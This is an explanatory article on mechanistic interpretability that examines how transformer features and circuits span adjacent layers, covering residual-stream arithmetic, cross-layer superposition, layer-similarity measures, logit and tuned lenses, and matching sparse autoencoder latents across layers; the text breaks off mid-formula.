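# Features and circuits that span several adjacent transformer layers

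## What it means for a feature or circuit to span several layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) in a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. At every layer, the network holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Interpretability researchers study what those vectors represent and how the network gets from them to its output. They regularly find the same property, such as the text being French or the current word naming a city, represented in a run of neighbouring layers. They also find tasks that seem to need an unbroken run of layers. A feature's span is the run of layers that represent the property, and a circuit's span is the run of layers it uses to carry out its task.

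It is fairly easy to detect that a feature spans several layers, but hard to tell what the span consists of. If a detector for "city" fires at ten layers in a row, one early layer may have supplied the information and the rest passed it along. All ten may also have contributed, or the detector may be responding to something else. Anyone who wants to remove the feature needs to know which of these is true to decide which layers to change.

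### The residual stream

A layer consists of an attention sublayer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Let x₀ be the embedding, the vector a token starts with, and let aₖ and mₖ be the updates from the attention sublayer and the MLP of layer k. The vector after layer n is then

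xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. In the usual shorthand, a sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding its update.

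If layer 3 adds a vector v, then v is one of the terms in x₃ and remains one in x₄, x₅ and x₂₀, because every later step only adds further terms. No layer has to copy or refresh v, and a later sublayer can remove it only by adding −v. Two layers can therefore interact directly however far apart they are. The product of layer 3's output weights and layer 20's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", determines how strongly layer 20 picks up what layer 3 wrote.

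Cancelling does happen, and it is to be expected because space in the stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. They reported hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) free up space by writing the negative of what they read. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* later described a clear instance in gelu-4l, a four-layer model. One head in layer 0, the first layer, writes a vector that stays in the stream at about full strength until the end of layer 1. In layer 2, six heads write in the opposite direction, and their combined contribution is about −0.90 times the original, so almost nothing remains. The pattern held over 300 prompts. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the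 input that determines what the layer-2 heads write, most of the cancelling stopped, which shows that the six heads were responding to that particular output.

The sum above leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each sublayer reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider this omission tolerable because, for any fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplication by a single number once neighbouring weights absorb the rest. A persistent vector therefore keeps its size in the sum, but if the whole stream grows, later layers read a scaled-down version of the vector.

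Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with several parallel streams and, between layers, a mixing matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. This mixing can move a written vector from one stream to another but leaves its total across the streams unchanged. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measured the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found modest mixing, mostly in early layers, while from layer 22 to layer 42 each stream mostly continued on its own. Attention Residuals, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), departs further from the plain sum by making each layer's input a weighted average of all earlier outputs, with weights that sum to one and depend on the token. A write can then nearly vanish from a later layer's input without being cancelled, if its weight is near zero. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*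 (2026) uses a compromise in which outputs are still simply added within blocks of four layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. The arithmetic below also assumes a single stream.

### Features, superposition, dictionaries and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors the network computes). If d is a vector of length one pointing in that direction, the dot product of d with the residual stream gives the strength of the feature, and adding more of d to the stream should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers don't yet know how generally this linear picture holds. Barez and colleagues cite as supporting evidence that simple linear probes can read many properties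 from activations and that researchers can steer models by adding single directions, but they note that some documented features occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions. They also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the model's only representation of it. For example, a model may encode refusal in a complicated way across several layers and components, even though one direction is enough to increase or reduce it.

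Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as what happens when a readout along one feature's direction also picks up the overlapping features. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is ½, so four units of one feature produce a reading of 2 along the other, even when the other is absent. Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. Superposition is widely believed to occur in large language models, but this remains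 a hypothesis.

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions, so they have to come from data, and the usual tool is a dictionary. The commonest sort, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes the activation vector h at one layer, converts it into a much longer list z of which only a few entries are nonzero, and rebuilds h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by those entries. Training minimises

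‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding, the right-hand term penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Each entry of z is a latent. Many latents turn out to track something a person can name, but nothing in the training guarantees that a latent corresponds to a feature the model itself uses. An ordinary SAE also sees a single layer. A researcher who trains one at every layer of a model may well find a "city" latent in ten of the dictionaries, because each has learned the same persistent direction from scratch.

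A circuit describes how features or components combine to produce a behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and whose edges are the causal links between them. Induction heads are the standard example. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", a model can use two heads to continue with "Sally". The first head records, at each position, which token came just before. The second, in a later layer, attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second head relies on the first head's output.

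### Five explanations of a span

Persistence is the simplest way for a feature to span several layers. One layer writes the feature, and the residual stream carries it forward, so it appears at every later layer. A feature may span thirty layers this way even though only one layer wrote it, and measuring it at each layer then measures the same vector thirty times. Switching the feature off requires intervening on the layer that wrote it or subtracting the vector at a later layer.

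In cross-layer superposition, several layers each write part of a feature without depending on the others' contributions, and each part alone may be too weak to notice. The term extends ordinary superposition, in which a feature belongs to a combination of neurons within one layer, to combinations of neurons from several layers, as though those layers were a single wide one.

Amplification also involves several writes, but they depend on one another, because a later layer reads the feature and writes more of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like an example in a language model whose MLPs were replaced with transcoders, which have sparser and more readable units. The prompt was the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which Denmark completes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph of influences contained a seven-step path made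 up entirely of Copenhagen features. With transcoders whose units could write to many layers at once, all seven steps collapsed into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other in a chain. The cross-layer graph doesn't show that chain, so it is wrong on this point if the model really works this way.

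Weak evidence suggests that amplification is common in later layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream it is added to. The two are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers and increasingly aligned towards the end, as they would be if late layers mostly strengthened what is already there. But the comparison does not separate individual features, and layers that write independently along a direction already in use would produce the same alignment.

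A multi-step circuit is a chain in which one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into a different one, as with the two kinds of attention head in induction. The order of the layers matters here, unlike in cross-layer superposition. A researcher using a broad category can mistake such a chain for a single feature that persists across layers. In the Copenhagen example, a probe for "something to do with Denmark" might fire at every layer, even though the model switches from representing the city to representing the country partway through.

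The remaining possibility is that the tool reports the feature at layers where the model does not represent it. Shi and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 study by Karvonen and others, who trained dictionaries on a chess-playing transformer and scored them on how well their latents could reconstruct the board. At layer 1, where direct probing found little information about the board, the dictionary scored 0.52. When the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Most of the original score came from safe guesses about pieces that had not moved. Anyone who took that score at face value would have concluded that the model represents "board state" as early as layer 1.

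More than one of these explanations can apply to the same span. A feature that four layers build up together will usually persist afterwards, and a feature that later layers amplify must have originated earlier. We therefore want to know how much of a given span each explanation accounts for.

### Two layers as almost parallel branches

Of the five, cross-layer superposition is the one that most needs an argument, since layers run one after another and it is not obvious why a model would divide a single computation between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, supplied one. Let f and g be the updates that two consecutive layers compute. Starting from a stream x, the stream after both is

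y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The later layer receives x itself, plus whatever the earlier layer has just added. If g is insensitive to that addition, perhaps because it reads directions in which f did not write, then g(x + f(x)) is about equal to g(x), and

y ≈ x + f(x) + g(x)

When two layers run in parallel, their order doesn't matter, because both receive the same input and the residual stream adds their outputs. Two parallel MLPs are equivalent to one MLP with all the neurons of both. Consecutive layers are "almost parallel branches" because they differ from this arrangement only by one extra edge, through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

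Within one MLP, a feature can draw on many neurons. If two MLPs act almost like a single MLP, a feature could draw on neurons in both. Lindsey and colleagues add that this may be natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. If a task takes two sequential steps, an 18-layer model has many more layers than it needs, and there is no evident reason for training to confine each step to one layer.

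*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the approximation holds in a trained model, with the aim of making models faster. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and ran the two layers in each consecutive pair in parallel. Both layers received the same input, so the second ran without the first's contribution, which is the term that separates the two equations above. Doing this for the thirteen pairs from layer 4 to layer 29 cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.2 to 9.1. Groups of three performed worse than pairs.

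I̶t̶ 

is a middling result, and informative for that reason. A model whose every layer depended closely on the one before would have stopped producing sensible text, and this one did not. Yet perplexity went up by nearly half, so some of the dropped terms were doing real work. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, and a particular feature could depend wholly on the extra edge while most others ignore it.

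The description of such a computation therefore depends on the tool. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are present by layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, by something like a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three are still in the residual stream at layer L+4. If a researcher trains a separate SAE at each of the five layers, features 1 and 2 appear in all five dictionaries and feature 3 appears in three, for a total of thirteen latents. Connecting each feature to its copy in the next layer takes ten arrows, and representing the "and" operation takes another four, two for each layer that computes it. A dictionary that covers all the layers at once (a crosscoder) would ideally need three latents and two arrows.

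The three-latent graph is clearly the better summary of what the circuit computes, but it shows less accurately how the circuit computes it. It merges persistence, which accounts for most of the thirteen latents in the longer version, with the joint work of layers L+2 and L+3, so a reader who has only the short version cannot tell that two MLPs were involved. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified graph's causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model. They also found features that grow gradually over several layers of a real model, and note that these fit cross-layer superposition but would also fit a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies.

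### The same feature in four cases

A small calculation shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. Let d be a feature's direction, and let the reading at a layer be the dot product of d with the residual stream just after that layer. The reading is zero up to layer 2, and nothing cancels unless stated.

In case A (persistence), layer 3 writes 2 units along d and later layers write nothing along d. In case B (cross-layer superposition), layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 each write 0.5 units along d, regardless of what the others write. In case C (amplification), layer 3 writes 0.5 units along d, and layers 4 and 5 each double the amount present, so layer 4 adds 0.5 and layer 5 adds 1. In case D (a multi-step circuit), layer 3 writes 2 units along a direction e, perpendicular to d, and layer 4 converts them by adding 2 units along d and subtracting the 2 units along e.

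The last column shows the reading after layer 6 when the researcher ablates (removes) layer 3's write and lets the rest of the model run.

| Case | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 6, without layer 3's write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: persistence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: cross-layer superposition | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C: amplification | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
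| D: multi-step circuit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After layer 6 the four cases are indistinguishable. The whole series of readings helps to separate them but still does not determine the mechanism. Independent writes of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0 would produce the same readings as case C without any amplification. Case D gives the same readings as plain persistence after a write by layer 4, because a detector for d does not respond to e.

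The ablation removes only a quarter of the final reading in case B, but all of it in cases A, C and D. In A it removes the feature itself, in C it leaves the later layers with nothing to double, and in D it removes the input to the conversion.

One might hope to combine the two kinds of evidence, and for these four tidy cases that works, as no two rows of the table are the same. It stops working as soon as the cases get slightly less tidy. Let layer 3 write 0.5 along d and also 1 unit along e, and let layers 4 and 5 respond only to e, adding 0.5 and 1 along d. The readings are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2, and removing layer 3's write brings the last one to 0. Every number agrees with case C, yet no layer has amplified d. (Removing only the part of layer 3's write that lies along d would separate them, which is the sort of finer intervention that later experiments use.)

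Interference can also make a feature appear to span several layers when it is absent. Suppose layer 3 writes 4 units of an unrelated feature whose direction lies 60 degrees from d. The detector then reads 2 at every layer from 3 to 6, and 0 once the write is removed. These values match the row for case A exactly, even though the model never represented the feature. So neither the readings nor a single ablation can establish what a span consists of, and even both together may not be enough.

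## Similarity between the activations of adjacent layers

A researcher can compare whole activation vectors without a detector for any particular feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after a layer is usually high. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.95 for runs such as layers 23 to 28 of one model, and classes such layers as "idle" because they seem to contribute little new information. Other researchers use similarity maps to decide which layers to delete or to group into blocks. If high similarity were good evidence that a layer contributes little, most long spans would be cases of persistence.

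### Why high similarity is nearly guaranteed

If a layer adds a perpendicular update of norm 2 to a stream of norm (length) 10, the new norm is √104, or about 10.2, and the cosine between the old stream and the new one is 10/10.2 = 0.98. The cosine stays close to 1 even though the whole update is in a new direction. A cosine of 0.95 allows a perpendicular update about a third as long as the stream, so a layer that looks idle by this measure may be writing a good deal.

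Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the norm of each layer's update as a fraction of the norm of the resulting stream. The mean ranged from 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M to 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. If the updates were perpendicular to the incoming stream, these fractions would give cosine similarities between adjacent layers of about 0.84 and 0.98. Adjacent layers may therefore look more similar in deeper models simply because each update is a smaller fraction of the stream.

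The same study works out the effect exactly for another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let H and H′ hold the activations of two layers, with one row per text passage and the column averages removed. Then

CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

The CKA score is 1 if the passages have the same pattern of similarities to one another at both layers, even if the layers use different directions. If every layer adds an update with the same covariance Σ, uncorrelated with all the other updates, then the residual stream has covariance iΣ at layer i and jΣ at a later layer j. The covariance between the two is iΣ, because they share only the first i updates. The CKA is then i²/(i·j), or i/j, so layers 30 and 31 score 0.97 even though no two layers' updates are correlated.

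Across sixteen language models, the average CKA between neighbouring layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In simulated 32-layer streams made of unrelated updates, it was 0.91 or more. Gahtan and colleagues also combined the scores between layers at all distances into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all L layers are alike and L if they are unrelated. Unrelated updates give an effective depth of 2L/(L+1), which stays below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of the sixteen models had effective depths 20 to 44 percent below that value, mainly because their updates were correlated.

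Trained models therefore have some redundancy beyond what addition alone produces, but untrained models have similar effective depths. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.5 with its trained weights and 1.1 with random ones, while Qwen3.5-4B has about 1.1 with trained weights and 1.5 with random ones. A network with random weights has learned no features, so a similar effective depth in a trained network is poor evidence that learned features persist across layers.

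Two experiments give evidence about why adjacent layers are similar. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model that multiplied the residual stream by a factor γ before adding each sublayer's output. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.25 reduced the CKA between neighbouring layers from 0.96 to 0.52, but the model never learned to do better than guessing characters by their overall frequency. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) added a training penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers towards 1. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on the SuperGLUE language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1, which suggests that similarity between layers does not mean they contribute little.

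### Linear maps from one layer to the next

Razzhigaev and colleagues are better known for a different result, which set off some speculation that transformers do little more than linear algebra. They centred the activations X and Y of two consecutive layers, scaled each set to norm 1, and looked for the matrix A that best predicts one from the other:

linearity = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

The score was about 0.99 in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Here too, much of the score comes from each layer adding its update to the old stream. In the example above, even if no linear map can predict any of the update of norm 2, a linear map can still copy the old stream. The old stream makes up 100 of the 104 units of squared length, so the score is 0.96. Subtracting the earlier layer's activations and predicting only the update gives a score of 0 in this example. When Razzhigaev and colleagues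 made this subtraction on real models, the score dropped significantly, and they attribute part of the original score to the small norm of what each layer adds.

The part of a layer's output that a linear map misses may matter even when it is small. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each neighbourhood of similar activations, replaced the layer's output with the map's prediction, and ran the rest of the model. The rank correlation between the size of the map's error and the change in the final prediction was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the functionally important computation is concentrated in what the maps miss. The correlation supports this less than it seems to, because larger errors of almost any kind would disturb the output more.

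### Shared means and massive activations

Vectors can also be similar because they share a component that doesn't depend on the text. Suppose that at two layers every token's vector consists of the same mean vector, of norm 8, plus a perpendicular part of norm 6 that depends on the token. Even if the token-dependent parts at the two layers are unrelated, the cosine is 64/100 = 0.64. Centring, or subtracting each layer's mean vector before comparing, removes this shared component but not the similarity that comes from adding small updates to a large stream. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, centred the vectors over 10 million tokens and still found that neighbouring layers grew more similar as models got larger.

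It is also of limited use against massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains, for image models, that adding the same large number to the same coordinate of two vectors raises their cosine. For example, two perpendicular vectors of norm 10 that are both zero at some coordinate have a cosine of 0.90 once that coordinate is 30 in both.

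Massive activations are a clear case of a write that persists across layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once one has emerged, its token's vector keeps a stable norm through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that when the residual connections are removed, massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely fail to propagate. Because the vector is nearly the same for every input, a similarity score that it dominates is not evidence about a "French" or "city" feature. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the vector at the "sink" token, which attracts a large share of attention, keeps a cosine similarity near 1 across the later layers, while the similarity at other tokens falls steadily as the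 layers get further apart.

The obvious controls for outliers are to leave out the first token, scale every token's vector to the same length, or remove the directions of greatest variance. These controls can lower the measured similarity between layers, but Gahtan and colleagues found cases where they raised it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm at the first token spikes to about 310 times the usual size at layer 2. Excluding that token moved the model's effective depth from 24 percent below the figure expected if layers' updates were unrelated to 41 percent below, so activations at the remaining tokens were more similar from layer to layer than the full average had suggested. Gemma-3-12b, the only model that started above that figure, fell well below it under every control. Presumably a spike that arises abruptly makes the layers on either side of it look different.

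### Comparing updates instead of streams

A more direct control is to compare only what each layer adds to the residual stream, leaving out what has already accumulated there. Gahtan and colleagues did this with CKA in six models and found scores between 0.60 and 0.85 for the updates of neighbouring layers. These scores don't establish that the layers write a feature together, because CKA ignores rotations. Two layers that read almost the same input can produce related patterns of output while writing in quite different directions.

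The cosine between two layers' updates reflects their relative direction, and it is sometimes negative. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers at the same token in a Llama model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and counted a cosine below −0.1 as opposition. A layer's contributions lie mostly in about 500 to 800 of those dimensions, so they overlap more by chance than random vectors would. The study therefore took its baseline from adjacent layers at different tokens, where the cosine averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. Most of the opposing pairs had cosines between −0.15 and −0.25, well outside that range. The cosine between successive residual streams can stay close to 1 even when one layer partly undoes what the previous layer wrote.

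One can also measure the cosine similarity between an update and the stream it is added to, as in the earlier evidence for amplification. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, interpret a cosine near zero as a sign that the update writes a new feature, a negative cosine as a sign that it erases one, and a positive cosine as a sign that it strengthens one. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school maths problems, the cosines were negative through much of the first half of the network. They turned positive around the middle, where the updates also became much smaller relative to the stream. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar change of sign in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in most cases between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the layers.

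The cosine does not reliably distinguish erasing existing content from adding new content. An update with −1 unit along the stream and 5 units in a new direction has a cosine of about −0.2 and would count as erasure, though nearly all of it is new. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that superposition may undermine the interpretation. The results can also depend on the task. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found lower cosines on relational problems with more steps in almost all its Pythia models, but Hu and colleagues found that the cosine changed sign at much the same depth on text ranging from everyday writing to competition mathematics.

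### The logit lens and the tuned lens

All these measures use the whole residual stream. Two methods called lenses isolate the part relevant to predicting the next token. The logit lens (2020) takes the stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These operations normally follow the last layer, so the scores show what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

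Csordás and colleagues used the lens to check their account of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. From about the middle of the network, the lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction, and its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's. Hu and colleagues tried to locate this change more precisely by finding the layer at which the divergence between the two predictions falls below half its maximum. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this happened between layers 57 and 60, depending on the task, more than ten layers after the cosines had changed sign (layers 43 to 46). For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same rule gave layer 20 on one task, 24 on another and 1 on a third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

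The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent a token in the same directions as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, feature drift makes the results hard to interpret. The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a translation for each layer,

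x′ = x + Wx + b

and then decoding x′ in place of x. Training chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. The resulting predictions tend to converge smoothly, with each layer's better than the last. (Lawson and colleagues borrowed these translations for a dictionary trained on all layers at once.)

If a feature's direction drifts, the logit lens misses the feature at early layers, so its span looks too short. The tuned lens can make a span look too long. Suppose that in the earlier analogy the stream at layer 5 contains only "Copenhagen" and the model derives "Denmark" at layer 12. The two words appear together in the training text, so W can learn to map the "Copenhagen" direction to the "Denmark" direction, and the lens will then predict "Denmark" from layer 5 onwards. The information needed to derive "Denmark"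 was available at layer 5, but the model had not yet derived it.

### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

If most of a later layer's activation is predictable from an earlier one, it is natural to subtract the predictable part and study the rest. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, did this with sparse autoencoders. They chose a few layers of a model and, for each consecutive pair, fitted an affine map (a matrix A plus a constant vector c) on 500,000 tokens. They then trained the later layer's dictionary on the remainder,

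r = h_later − (A·h_earlier + c)

and added the prediction back when rebuilding the full activation. In Pythia-1.4B they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B they used sets of layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart. The maps explained a large fraction of the later layers' variance in both models, and in Gemma the fraction fell as the spacing grew.

With the predictable part removed, the dictionaries were less redundant. Poduval and colleagues compared each dictionary direction with its closest match among the others. In Pythia, with 80 latents active at a time, the average cosine similarity was 0.189, against 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. The new dictionaries reconstructed less of the raw variance in Pythia (78 to 86 percent, against 82 to 90), but they often preserved the model's behaviour better. Replacing all the chosen Gemma layers with reconstructions in a single run raised the model's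 prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half the increase with ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). In Pythia, the advantage in such runs appeared only with 160 or more active latents. Part of the advantage may come from using more latents, since the reconstruction at the last layer uses the active latents of every earlier dictionary as well as its own.

The latents were also better for classifying text. With only the best latent for each task, accuracy in Gemma rose from 0.786 to 0.840. In Pythia, they were mostly worse for deleting a misleading cue without damaging the useful signal. The part that Poduval and colleagues subtract evidently contains something necessary for such interventions.

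The predictable part can include more than persistence. In each of the four earlier cases, a feature reaches a reading of 2 by layer 6. If its strength varies from input to input while the proportions stay fixed, an affine map from layer 3 to layer 6 predicts the reading perfectly in all four. The map multiplies by 1 under persistence and by 4 under amplification or cross-layer superposition, and in the multi-step circuit it turns direction e into direction d. The remainder along d is zero every time, so subtracting the prediction removes all four mechanisms. A multiplier well above 1 suggests further writing, but the map can't distinguish layers that amplify from layers that write independently.

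Only nonlinear computation survives the subtraction, and only part of it. Suppose a later layer computes the logical "and" of two independent features. The best affine map predicts two-thirds of the variance of the result if each feature is present in half of all inputs, but only about 2 percent if each is present in 1 percent of inputs. The method is therefore best at isolating new combinations of rare features.

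### Growing norms

Lawson and colleagues found that the mean norm of the residual stream rose with depth in the models they studied. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, excluding the first token, which behaves differently. Over 20 layers, it grows by a factor of 1.045²⁰, or about 2.4. A vector that one layer writes and no later layer changes therefore shrinks over those 20 layers to about 41 percent of its original size relative to the stream.

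Layers can add a great deal to the stream even at this modest growth rate. If each update is perpendicular to the stream, it must be about 30 percent as long as the stream to produce growth of 4.5 percent. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine of 0.96, and layers 20 apart have a cosine of 0.41, even though nothing has been erased. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) found this general pattern over 1,000 long passages of web text, where adjacent states were highly similar and the changes accumulated over depth. A layer can therefore be active even when its cosine with its neighbour is high, and earlier content can remain in the stream even when the cosine between distant layers is low.

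The growth matters because sublayers read the stream only after layer normalisation. A sublayer 20 layers later therefore receives the feature at 41 percent of its former strength, and may no longer respond to it unless training has given the sublayer larger weights in that direction. To keep the feature at full strength, the layers in between must add another 1.4 times the original amount.

The meaning of a flat reading across layers depends on whether the activations are normalised. In the raw stream, a flat reading is what we would expect if the feature simply persists. After normalisation, in a model whose norms grow like GPT2-XL's, it suggests that later layers have written more of the feature, either by amplifying it or independently. Many dictionaries normalise their inputs and keep only the strongest latents. In such a dictionary, a feature can drop out of the active latents even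 though it is still in the stream exactly as one layer wrote it, because newer and larger writes have displaced it.

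## Following sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer

Activation similarity treats the residual stream as one vector. A sparse autoencoder splits that vector into thousands of latents, so a researcher can check whether an individual latent, such as one for "French" at layer 8, has a counterpart at layer 9. Training puts each autoencoder's latents in an arbitrary order, so latent 500 at one layer is usually unrelated to latent 500 at the next. The researcher therefore needs a rule for matching latents across layers.

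### Matching by direction and by activation

From the activation h at its layer, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

One choice of σ, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Another, JumpReLU, keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold θ learned separately for each latent. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of latent i.

One way to match latents across layers is by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, which requires only the weights. The other is to match latents that fire on the same tokens, which requires running a lot of text through the model. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 10 million tokens and the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For each pair of latents in adjacent layers, they computed the Pearson correlation between activations and the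 Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They also measured how often each latent fires when the other does, which can reveal a computation, whereas the two symmetric measures detect only copies. For instance, a layer-2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 latents also fired, one for Baltic places and one for names connected with Estonia, which resembles a logical "and".

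If a feature persists, both rules should match its latents across layers. If a later layer rewrites the same information in a new direction, the two latents fire together but point in different directions, so only the second rule matches them. The second rule can also pair latents for different things that tend to occur together, such as Copenhagen and Denmark.

Neither rule distinguishes persistence from amplification or cross-layer superposition. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation both ignore scale, so they miss the growth in a feature's strength that would suggest later layers are also writing the feature.

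### SAE Match

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, a four-step method that pairs all the latents of two layers by their weights.

1. Multiply each latent's decoder column by its threshold θ, and divide its encoder row and encoder bias by θ. The threshold becomes 1 and the SAE's output stays the same. This "folding" matters because decoder columns normally have length one at every layer, while the thresholds grow along with the norm of the stream.
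2. For every latent i at layer A and every latent j at layer B, compute the squared distance between their folded weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing π that minimises the total distance. For decoder columns w, this is Σᵢ ‖wᵢ(A) − w_π(i)(B)‖². The columns' lengths contribute the same amount whatever the pairing, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products. A standard solver for assignment problems finds the answer.
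4. To link layers further apart, chain the pairings between the layers in between, or match the two end layers directly.

Balagansky and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer from the public Gemma Scope collection. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of the matched latents and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Almost no pairs were labelled "same" in the first ten layers, but the share rose after that. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

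The poor matches in early layers may come from uneven sparsity across the dictionaries. In the first six layers, the average number of active latents per token varies between 59 and 141 from one dictionary to the next, but from layer 6 to layer 24 it stays between 69 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more even sparsity, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better.

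They also used the pairings to skip a layer. They took the latents active at layer t, relabelled them as their partners at layer t+1, decoded them with that layer's dictionary and ran the rest of the model. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's output. Passing on layer t's reconstruction without relabelling worked at least as well, so the result mostly reflects the similarity of the residual streams at adjacent layers. It still suggests that the pairings in later layers are accurate enough to preserve that similarity.

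### Where a latent came from

A one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner, including those for features that have only just appeared. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped this constraint and worked backwards. For a latent with direction f in the stream after a layer, they computed

s = max over k of (f · wₖ)

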